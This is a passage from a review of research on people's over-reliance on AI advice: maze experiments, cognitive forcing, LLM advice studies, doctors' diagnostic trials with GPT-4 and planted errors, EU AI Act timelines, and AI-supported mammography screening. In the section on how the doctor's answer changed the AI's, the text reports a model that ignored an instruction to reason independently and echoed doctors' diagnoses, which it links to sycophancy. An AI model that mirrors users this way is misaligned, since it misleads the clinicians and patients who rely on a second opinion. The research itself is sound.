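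Ventura and colleagues also expected people's judgements to become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but found no evidence that they did. Participants never learned which lesions were really melanomas, so they had little to learn from. A re-analysis of many earlier experiments links explanations to better results when people also receive outcome feedback. Feedback is not sufficient, though, because both Bansal and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues gave it after every answer, and explanations still did not improve accuracy overall.

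## Experiments on getting people to check AI advice

Explanations may fail because checking one can take as much work as doing the task. To check an argument about a law school admission question, a person has to read the passage and think through the options, and by then has mostly answered it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people who accept advice unchecked are often making a strategic choice about effort. If so, designers could get people to check more by making checking easier or more rewarding.

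### The cost of checking

They tested this with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which connected to the start. A simulated AI picked an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

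A person in this position can accept the AI's answer, solve the maze alone, or check the path and solve the maze only if the path is broken. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 points and effort has a price on the same scale. Solving costs 1 point in an easy maze and 4 in a hard one. Tracing a highlighted path costs 0.5, and following one written out in words ("left, up, right") costs 2. If solving and checking always lead to the right answer, the average gains are:

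| | Accept | Solve alone | Check the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, highlighted path | 8 | 9 | 9.3 |
| Hard maze, highlighted path | 8 | 6 | 8.7 |
| Hard maze, written path | 8 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Hard maze, written path, double reward | 16 | 16 | 17.2 |

The 8.7, for example, is 10 points minus 0.5 for tracing the path and 0.8 for having to solve a fifth of the mazes, at 4 points each.

In the easy maze, people do better solving it themselves than blindly accepting the AI's answer, so they should catch its errors with or without an explanation. In the hard maze, people who see only the AI's answer do best to accept it. If they also see a highlighted path, checking the answer becomes the best choice. If the path is written out instead, checking it is too much trouble unless the reward doubles.

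More generally, checking beats accepting when

c < (1 − p) × (R − s)

where c is the cost of the check, p the AI's accuracy, R the reward and s the cost of solving the task alone. The more accurate the AI, the cheaper the check has to be. In the hard maze, a check is worth up to 1.2 points if the AI is right 80% of the time, but only 0.18 points if it is right 97% of the time.

### Five maze experiments

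Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 online workers in total, reusing some groups from one study in the next. They report effects as model estimates, apparently on a log-odds scale. The table shows these estimates as falls from 50%, for a person who would otherwise accept half of the AI's wrong answers.

| Study | People | What varied | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | AI's answer alone or with a highlighted path | No clear difference in easy or medium mazes; over-reliance fell from 50% to 15% in hard ones |
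| 2 | 340 | Written or highlighted path | Over-reliance fell from 50% to 16% with highlighting, in medium and hard mazes |
| 3 | 286 | How obvious the AI's mistake was | No over-reliance among 15 people whose path turned blue after crossing a wall |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Over-reliance fell from 50% to 28% with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Size of the maze, or type of path | People gave up more pay for an explanation in a harder maze, and for a highlighted path than for a written one |

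These results fit the account well. In hard mazes, the highlighted path also made people more accurate overall, which explanations had rarely done in earlier experiments.

But mazes suit the theory unusually well because anyone can see when a line crosses a wall. The researchers had first tried questions about Wikipedia passages, but found no large effect and stopped early. They concluded that the "hard" version, with five paragraphs to read, was easy to skim. That may be right, but they explained it this way only after seeing the results. In pilot tests, small changes such as adding a progress bar or naming the AI also affected what people did. Designers could rarely build the blue line in practice, since a system that can mark its own mistakes could usually avoid them.

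### Answers that people can verify

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) generalises what was special about the mazes. It argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours match may take a long search, but anyone can check a finished map border by border. Similarly, a passage from a trusted source lets people verify an answer about where Einstein was born. Highlighted words in a film review don't let people verify whether the review is positive, because a reviewer may praise the special effects and still call the film terrible.

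Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from earlier experiments and judged that explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five of them. In all five, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people who saw just the AI's answer and its confidence also did better than either alone. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the experiments' results when they judged which explanations allowed verification.

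If they are right, better explanations will not help much with many of the decisions people want AI for. Nobody can verify a forecast that a prisoner will reoffend, because the outcome depends partly on things that have not happened yet. Even an explanation that exposes bad reasoning may not show that the answer is wrong, since an AI can give the right answer for a wrong reason. A doctor who spots the bad reason still has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

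### Making people think first

Designers can also try to change how people approach the advice. Hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a doctor's first impression. Cognitive forcing applies the same idea to software by adding a step that makes people think before they can accept the AI's advice.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such steps. The 199 participants, all online workers, looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals.

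- On demand: the AI's suggestion appeared only if the person clicked a button.
- Update: the person chose first, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
- Wait: the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

Other participants saw the suggestion and its explanation at once, or had no AI. The results for picking the ingredient to remove were:

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
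|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but on the meals the AI got wrong they still did far worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy rose by only 1 point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the 19-point gain in accuracy on those meals should have added almost 5 points overall. The shortfall implies that people did roughly 5 points worse when the AI was right. On the full decision, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. No forcing step did significantly better than the others.

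Participants found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

The benefit also varied between participants. Buçinca and colleagues divided them by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Over-reliance on the ingredient choice fell from 77% to 57% among high scorers and from 50% to 37% among low scorers, though the drop among low scorers was not statistically significant. The researchers warn that forcing may widen the gap between the two groups. Their evidence for this is mixed, because on meals the AI got wrong, the share of correct ingredient choices rose by 21 points among high scorers and 17 among low scorers. Only the high scorers rated the forcing designs as less likeable and less trustworthy.

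Forcing does not always have its intended effect. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 participants made psychiatric judgements of violence risk. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that cognitive forcing only delays the software's recommendation and leaves the main problem in place, because the software still promotes a single answer. Miller describes two hypothetical friends. Bluster always says what you should do and why, while Prudence asks what you are considering, then offers evidence for and against it. Miller says most decision software resembles Bluster, but at a talk, only three of more than 100 people said they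 would prefer Bluster.

Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", works like Prudence. A tool for diagnosing skin lesions might narrow seven possible conditions to three. The doctor would then choose one and see which features of the lesion count for and against it. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who formed an early view and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better.

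The proposal is for important, infrequent decisions that leave time to explore. Miller concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence as well.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with 302 online workers, who judged whether the price of a house was low, medium or high. A fact about the house counted as evidence for a high price if it was more common among high-priced houses than among others. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence behind it. A second saw only that evidence. The third saw the evidence for and against each of the three prices, with no recommendation.

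| | AI's answer with evidence | Evidence for a hidden answer | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

People who saw evidence on every price took no longer than the others and gave slightly more accurate probabilities. Compared with giving a recommendation, this design cut over-reliance by 21 points and raised under-reliance by 7, which looks like a good trade-off.

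But the experimenters had chosen houses so that the AI was wrong on half of them. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, the same trade-off helps overall only when the AI is right less than about 76% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would accept about 2 fewer wrong answers and reject about 6 more right ones in every 100 cases.

Evidence can also mislead. For one house whose actual price was high, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and Le and colleagues report that every participant chose medium.

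### The trade with language models

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, looked for the same trade-off with advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They asked 400 online workers to answer two hard law school admission test questions and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. People answered, saw the advice and answered again. The study was designed so that about half the advice was bad.

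One group saw the plain advice. For the others, the researchers added a disclaimer telling people to verify it, highlighted the words to which the model had given a low probability, or left out the final answer so that people had to work it out from the model's reasoning. On the law school questions, counting only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice, the results were:

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Uncertain words highlighted | Answer left out |
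|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Rejected right advice | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |

Highlighting words and leaving out the answer reduced over-reliance most, but they also seem to have made people warier of good advice, although the increases in under-reliance on these questions were not statistically significant. The trade-off was clearer with the jars. When the researchers left out the last step of the calculation, the share of people who moved towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who ignored good advice rose from 9% to 33%.

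The disclaimer was the only measure that significantly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad, and it did so only on the law school questions. This was one favourable result among many comparisons, so it needs to be replicated. Bo and colleagues also expect people who see the same warning every day to learn to ignore it.

None of the measures significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers. On the law school questions, people's confidence rose more after wrongly following or rejecting the advice than after choosing correctly. Everyone in this experiment had to answer before seeing the advice, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing, so the experiment tested only what the other measures add to it.

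So lower over-reliance usually came with more under-reliance, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right and how harmful each kind of mistake is. A pharmacist might be willing to reject several correct recommendations to stop one fatal dose. Fok and Weld object to counting it as a failure every time a person accepts a wrong answer. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, an unsure person should accept the AI's answer, even though it will occasionally be wrong. They would judge people by whether they followed the more reliable option, their own judgment or the AI's, given what they knew at the time.

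### Work that is too long or too expert to check

All these measures assume that people who stop to think have some chance of finding the error. But making a patient wait 30 seconds or guess first does not give them the knowledge to check an AI's treatment plan. *VArify* (2026), which describes a tool for checking language models' answers about food science, makes the similar criticism that forcing steps encourage people to reflect but do not show them where the failure is. It also cites a study in which even specialists in knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) over-trusted wrong answers that came with helpful-looking diagrams.

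Length is a separate problem because it makes every check take more effort. One response is to divide the work into pieces that people can check. According to *AI Watchdog*, users were better at verifying and steering an AI's data analysis when the software split it into steps and assumptions that they could edit. Another response is to let people question the AI. Fok and Weld's survey includes two experiments with questions about long texts. In the first, written arguments for the AI's answer did not help, but in the second, people who could question the AI did better than either they or the AI did alone.

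Contradictions are also easy to notice, since a reader can see that two statements conflict without knowing which is true. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the explanations were inconsistent. This helps only when the model's mistakes come with contradictions, so readers would not detect a long, consistent analysis that is wrong in this way.

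People who cannot check an AI's answer may still recognise the conditions in which the AI tends to fail. In an example from Fok and Weld, experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it is unreliable there. They can know this without working out the right exposure. But they learned it from seeing their own photographs, and many AI systems do not provide that kind of feedback.

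When people can't check a particular piece of advice, they have to rely on the system's general record. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study in which clinicians had no time to consider explanations of predictions about individual patients, and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. Such evidence could help them judge whether the tool was worth using, but not which of its predictions would be wrong.

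## Trials of doctors diagnosing with language models

Doctors ought to be better than online workers at checking an AI's advice, because they know the subject. Since late 2023, researchers have tested this in randomised trials in which doctors diagnose written cases (vignettes) with help from a general-purpose language model. Two trials used the same six vignettes and the same scoring, so they are unusually easy to compare.

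### GPT-4 as an optional tool

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 US doctors spent an hour on up to six vignettes describing real patients. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. The vignettes had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. The researchers also replaced phrases that would have given a diagnosis away, describing "livedo reticularis", for example, as a purple, red, lacy rash.

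For each patient, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from marked it out of 19:

| Part of the answer | Points available |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings that support them | 6 |
| Findings that count against them | 6 |
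| Final diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 |

The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better, so GPT-4 may have helped a little but probably not a lot. When the researchers themselves gave GPT-4 the cases, using a prompt they had refined beforehand, its median score was 92%.

GPT-4's 92% is a score on a 19-point scale, not the share of cases it diagnosed correctly. The final diagnosis was worth only 2 points. A doctor who got everything else right but left the findings against each diagnosis blank would have scored 68%. Language models rarely leave a box blank, so some of the gap between 74% and 92% may reflect thoroughness.

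Surprisingly, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored far below GPT-4 alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists the explanations that Goh and colleagues proposed: doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions. The trial tested none of these explanations. Doctors who dismissed a correct diagnosis from GPT-4 under-relied on it, but those who asked only a narrow question about a blood test may never have seen the diagnosis.

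A trial from the same period had a better result. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients, such as which tests to order and whether to treat, as information about each case arrived in stages. Doctors with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, those without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. The doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case and wrote more. Longer answers tended to score higher, partly because the graders did not deduct points for wrong statements. Adjusting for length reduced the advantage from 6.5 points to 3.7.

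### A system that compares two opinions

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), reused Goh and colleagues' vignettes with a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. They changed the model's behaviour only through written instructions, without retraining it. The model produced five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps. It could then combine its diagnoses with the doctor's in a table that gave the source and a critique of each one. Doctors could question the model before submitting their final answers.

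The trial compared two orders of work among 70 doctors. In the AI-first group, 27 doctors pasted the case into the AI and read its analysis before writing their own. In the clinician-first group, 43 doctors wrote a complete answer using conventional resources, then pasted in both the case and their answer, and could then revise the answer. Requiring doctors to answer before they consult the AI is a form of cognitive forcing.

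| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| Clinician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then clinician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper also reports the AI's own score as 90% in its abstract and as a median of 89.5% in its discussion. The 87% figure comes from the same set of results as the doctors' averages, so it is the fairest comparison. By any of these figures, doctors with the AI did no better than the AI alone.

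The 75% in the table is the clinician-first group's score before they saw the AI's analysis. Part of their rise to 82% may come from looking at the case again, since some people improve an answer just by rereading it. No group in the trial took a second look without AI, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the improvement over the 2024 result, since doctors without AI scored about the same in both trials, as did the AI alone. This is plausible, but the trial had no comparison group using ordinary GPT-4. Its doctors were also more used to language models, with 39% using them at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. And the new system had everyone paste in the whole case, so nearly all of them saw a complete AI analysis. That step may have mattered more than the table comparing the two opinions. If so, a hospital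 could get most of the benefit by sending each case to the model automatically.

### Who should go first

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, because the researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. The AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most directly affect a patient's care. They may also have worked slightly faster.

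This is weak evidence for showing the AI's answer first, because the AI did so well on these vignettes that a doctor who simply copied it would also have done very well. The trial had no deliberately wrong advice, and it did not measure how many of the AI's mistakes the doctors missed. One doctor did notice that the AI had wrongly attributed a fever to a patient whose recorded temperature was only 99.6°F (37.6°C), and the AI's reply accepted the correction.

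Evidence from dermatology suggests that an AI is more persuasive, right or wrong, when it gives its answer first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* summarises a study by Orson Xu and colleagues, published in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with AI advice. When the AI was wrong, written explanations from a language model lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while primary care doctors' accuracy held steady. But even the doctors deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own, especially if the answer included a written explanation.

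Whether doctors should see the AI's answer before or after forming their own view depends on how often the AI is wrong and whether they can tell. Showing the answer first will usually raise average accuracy if the AI is more accurate than the doctor on nearly every kind of case. But if the AI's mistakes are common or unusually harmful, it is worth taking an extra minute to let the doctor form a view first.

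In the clinician-first group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctors saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. A good average can therefore include patients who would have been better off without the AI.

### How the doctor's answer changed the AI's

Asking the doctor to go first is supposed to produce two independent opinions. Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering what the doctor had written, but one of the researchers noticed during the sessions that it did not seem to be doing this.

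They checked this by taking 29 cases from each group, matched by vignette, and comparing the AI's lists with the diagnoses that clinician-first doctors had written down. In the AI-first group, where the AI had not seen a doctor's answer, its five diagnoses included all three of the matched doctor's in 1 of the 29 cases. In the clinician-first group, they included all three in 14. The recommended next steps overlapped completely in 24% of AI-first cases and 52% of clinician-first cases.

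A language model generates each word from all the text it is given, and an instruction to ignore part of that text does not remove it. Training can add to the problem, because developers adjust models towards answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like agreement. Everett and colleagues link their finding to models' tendency to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy.

If three of the AI's five diagnoses repeat the doctor's, at most two can be new. The doctor may also take the overlap as confirmation, even though the AI partly copied it from the doctor's list, and so count the same evidence twice. These effects could help explain why the clinician-first group did worse on final diagnoses and next steps, but so could doctors' reluctance to give up an answer they had already written.

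The comparison covered only two of the six vignettes, and the researchers planned it after seeing the transcripts, but a jump from 1 case to 14 is hard to attribute to chance. A fairly simple remedy is for software to send the model the case without the doctor's answer, store the result, and reveal it once the doctor has answered. This prevents either from seeing the other's view too early and avoids relying on the model to disregard something it has read.

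### Planted errors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested how doctors respond to wrong advice from a language model in their 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They diagnosed six vignettes in 75 minutes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had deliberately introduced errors for three of the six vignettes.

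| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the difference in reasoning scores was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The 73.3% is an average over three sound cases and three flawed ones. If the doctors in that group did as well on the sound cases as the other group did, they scored about 62% on the flawed ones. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the errors probably lowered the scores of those who read them by more than the difference between the group averages.

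Qazi and colleagues concluded that the errors caused automation bias. The clinical reasoning researchers Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information, not a bias towards machines. Doctors would presumably also do worse if a colleague or a textbook misled them. To show that the machine made the difference, the trial would have needed another group that received the same wrong advice under a colleague's name.

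In *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's entry in a registry of planned experiments, Akhtar (2025) wrote that a larger gap between the groups would indicate stronger automation bias. But such a gap measures over-reliance, which can occur without automation bias. The trial still found a good deal of over-reliance among doctors with more AI training than most, and a misdiagnosis harms the patient whatever caused the over-reliance.

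The right remedy depends on why doctors follow wrong advice. If they give machines too much credit, telling them so might help. If the advice is plausible and they can't see what is wrong with it, they need help finding the error. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than none.

### Accuracy cues and a traffic light

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to provide that help in a follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. This time all 72 doctors, again trained in using AI, could consult recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in three of six cases. Half the doctors saw the recommendations as plain text. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a percentage rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

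According to the registration, as copied by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) were each to rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software would average the ratings to set the colour of the light. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the tests, orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80%, for example, ratings of 90, 75 and 60% would average 75% and give red, while ratings of 95, 90 and 85% would average 90% and give orange. Green would require all three ratings to be 100%, so in practice the doctor would mostly have to notice red.

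Doctors who saw the two cues, the light and ChatGPT's test record, scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging for a display that takes a few seconds to read and, unlike a general warning, shows doctors where to look. Because the same doctors saw both cues, the trial can't separate their effects.

The 7.6-point gain also averages cases with flawed advice and cases with sound advice, so it could hide a loss on the sound ones. A gain of 17.2 points on the flawed cases and a loss of 2 on the sound ones would produce the same average. If the AI were wrong in one case out of ten instead of one out of two, those effects would almost exactly cancel out. Whether the light would help in a hospital therefore depends on how often it makes doctors doubt good advice.

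Planted errors may also be easier for the light to detect than real ones. GPT-5.1 gave the advice and was also one of the three models that rated it. When researchers alter its recommendation, it can detect the difference from what it would have produced. But it may well be confident in its own mistakes, and the other two models may share them because they learned from much of the same text. A fairer test would use errors that ChatGPT actually made.

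The 7.6-point gain in this trial is not directly comparable to the 7-point gain in Everett's, because the two trials scored answers differently. The copy of the registration at Syfrah (2026) assigns 18 points to the most accurate top diagnosis and 1 point to each plausible diagnosis or correct finding. Graders in the Goh and Everett trials gave the final diagnosis 2 points out of 19.

### What the EU will require

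These trials bear on Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to stay aware of automation bias. The Act describes this bias as a tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output, a description broad enough to cover both sides of the argument about Qazi and colleagues' first trial.

Awareness alone seems to offer weak protection. The doctors in that trial had spent 20 hours learning about language models and how to judge their output, yet the planted errors still lowered their scores by 14 points. Nobody tested untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have helped, but a large problem clearly remained. In the follow-up, every doctor had some training, and those who also received a signal about each case did better. A company that wanted to achieve the purpose of Article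 14 would therefore add to the warning in its manual by showing users which outputs are doubtful, and would test whether this helps them reject bad advice without rejecting much good advice. The article requires that people be able to stay aware, but it sets no standard for how many errors they should catch.

The requirement does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed it. The new dates cover sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, and Article 14 is among them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives two dates:

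- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment, education and access to essential services
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices

Most diagnostic software would fall under the later date. That could change again, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on medical devices would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws. These rules also might not cover the situation that the trials studied, because a doctor who consults an ordinary chatbot may be using software that its maker never offered as a medical device.

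### From written cases to clinics

A vignette gives the doctor a summary written by another doctor. Someone has asked the patient the right questions, examined them, ordered tests and left out most of what turned out to be irrelevant. In a clinic, this is much of the work of diagnosis, and a language model can only reason about the information it is given. Everett and colleagues add that models are trained on a great deal of text that includes vignettes, so the format may raise their scores. The 87% and 92% scores for GPT-4 alone are therefore poor guides to how well it would diagnose a patient who has just walked in.

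Over-reliance could be better or worse in practice than in a trial. A busy doctor has less time to check advice than a participant who has ten minutes for each case and no patients waiting. But a practising doctor can also examine the patient's abdomen or wait for a blood test, which may expose a mistake that rereading the case would not. Errors in practice are also unlikely to appear in half of all cases, and doctors who rarely meet them may stop looking for them, as Bainbridge's plant operators did.

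Researchers have begun testing these systems in conditions closer to practice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which an AI listened to simulated consultations and made suggestions while the doctor was still questioning the patient. This study also found signs of over-reliance. In a 2026 study in *Science*, a language model outperformed doctors at several reasoning tasks, and the researchers called for trials on real patients before hospitals adopt such systems. According to EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning*, they pointed out that doctors also depend on scans and bedside examination, which current systems handle less well.

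In 2025, Robert Korom and colleagues at the clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI reported the largest early result from real clinics, covering 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool called AI Consult, built on GPT-4o, and others did not. The tool read the clinician's notes in the background and showed a green, yellow or red light, with red for possible safety problems. It responded only to what the clinician had already written, and interrupted only when it found something serious. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

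The study provides better evidence of usefulness than any vignette can, though OpenAI helped run it and has an interest in the result. The reviewers also judged care from the written notes, so a tool that prompted clinicians to write fuller notes could have made their care look better than it was. The study found no statistically significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. Most primary care patients get better anyway, so only a very large trial could show whether fewer errors in the notes meant healthier patients.

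## Cancer screening with AI: dividing the reading and losing practice

The effect of AI on patients is easier to judge in cancer screening than in primary care. If a radiologist misses a cancer on a mammogram (a breast X-ray), the woman will often get a diagnosis before her next screening, and a cancer registry will record it. Researchers can therefore count missed cancers as well as those found at screening.

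In European screening programmes, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. Radiologists are scarce, and they find cancer in only about 5 of every 1,000 women screened. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI could decide which scans need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported reading or to the usual two radiologists.

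### How the AI divided the scans

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure for the AI-supported group:

1. The AI, a commercial system called Transpara, gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers set the scale so that roughly a tenth of scans get each score.
2. A scan with a score of 1 to 9 goes to one radiologist. A scan with a score of 10 goes to two, and the second can see the first one's assessment.
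3. The radiologist sees the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10 the AI also marks suspicious areas, but the radiologist reads the scan without the marks first and then turns them on.
4. The AI flags roughly the riskiest 1% of scans. Radiologists have instructions to recall these women for more tests unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.
5. The radiologist clears the woman, recalls her, or takes a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decide together.

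Hiding the marks at first gives the radiologist a chance to form an independent view of the image. Lång and colleagues wanted the score, by contrast, to influence the radiologists, who would know that cancer was very unlikely in a scan scored 3 and fairly likely in one scored 10. They hoped this would reduce false alarms among low-scoring scans and missed cancers among high-scoring ones.

The radiologists used their own judgment when the AI flagged a scan. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, the AI flagged 490 scans as extra high risk. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling the other 301 could have raised false alarms in the AI-supported group by almost half.

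### What the trial found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening, the false alarms and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years.

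| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Nobody measured the time saved, but Lång and colleagues estimated that, at 50 scans an hour, one radiologist would have needed 4.6 fewer months to read the scans of the first 80,000 women.

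The result for interval cancers is less certain. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), a breast radiologist describes it as a 12% reduction. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported reading would lead to at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading, and the upper limit of 18% just meets that standard.

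The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Because the women were assigned at random, about equally many in each group should have had cancer. Chance may account for some of the other 65. The rest are probably cancers that would otherwise have come to light more than two years later, or never. Finding a cancer early can save lives, but finding one that would never have come to light leads to unnecessary treatment.

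Hernström and colleagues give some reasons to think that many of the extra cancers mattered. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Each group had three of the lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. The next round of screening should help settle the question, since finding cancers early with AI should leave fewer to find in that group.

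The trial changed the number of readers, what they knew about the risk, and the marks on the image all at once, so it can't show which of these changes helped. It also had no group in which the AI read alone, and it involved one country, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists.

The advantage in detection grew from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have come to trust the AI more as they learned which of the recalled women had cancer. Users of many AI systems lack such outcome feedback, but here it is one-sided, because radiologists soon learn whether a woman they recalled has cancer but may not find out for two years that a woman they cleared had it.

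### When to pass a case to a person

In MASAI, at least one radiologist still read every scan. Under full deferral, the AI would decide some cases alone and pass the rest to a person. If all mistakes are equally bad and the person's time costs nothing, the best rule for a case x is:

pass x to the person if e<sub>person</sub>(x) < e<sub>AI</sub>(x)

Here e is the expected error, the probability of a wrong decision on cases like x. Suppose 100 scans fall into three types, with these invented error rates:

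| Type of scan | Scans | AI's error | Radiologist's error | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 70 | 2% | 4% | AI |
| Dense tissue | 20 | 20% | 10% | Radiologist |
| Faint specks | 10 | 30% | 40% | AI |

Over 100 scans, the AI alone would make 8.4 errors on average and the radiologist alone 8.8. If the radiologist reads only the 20 scans with dense tissue and the AI decides the rest, the total falls to 6.4.

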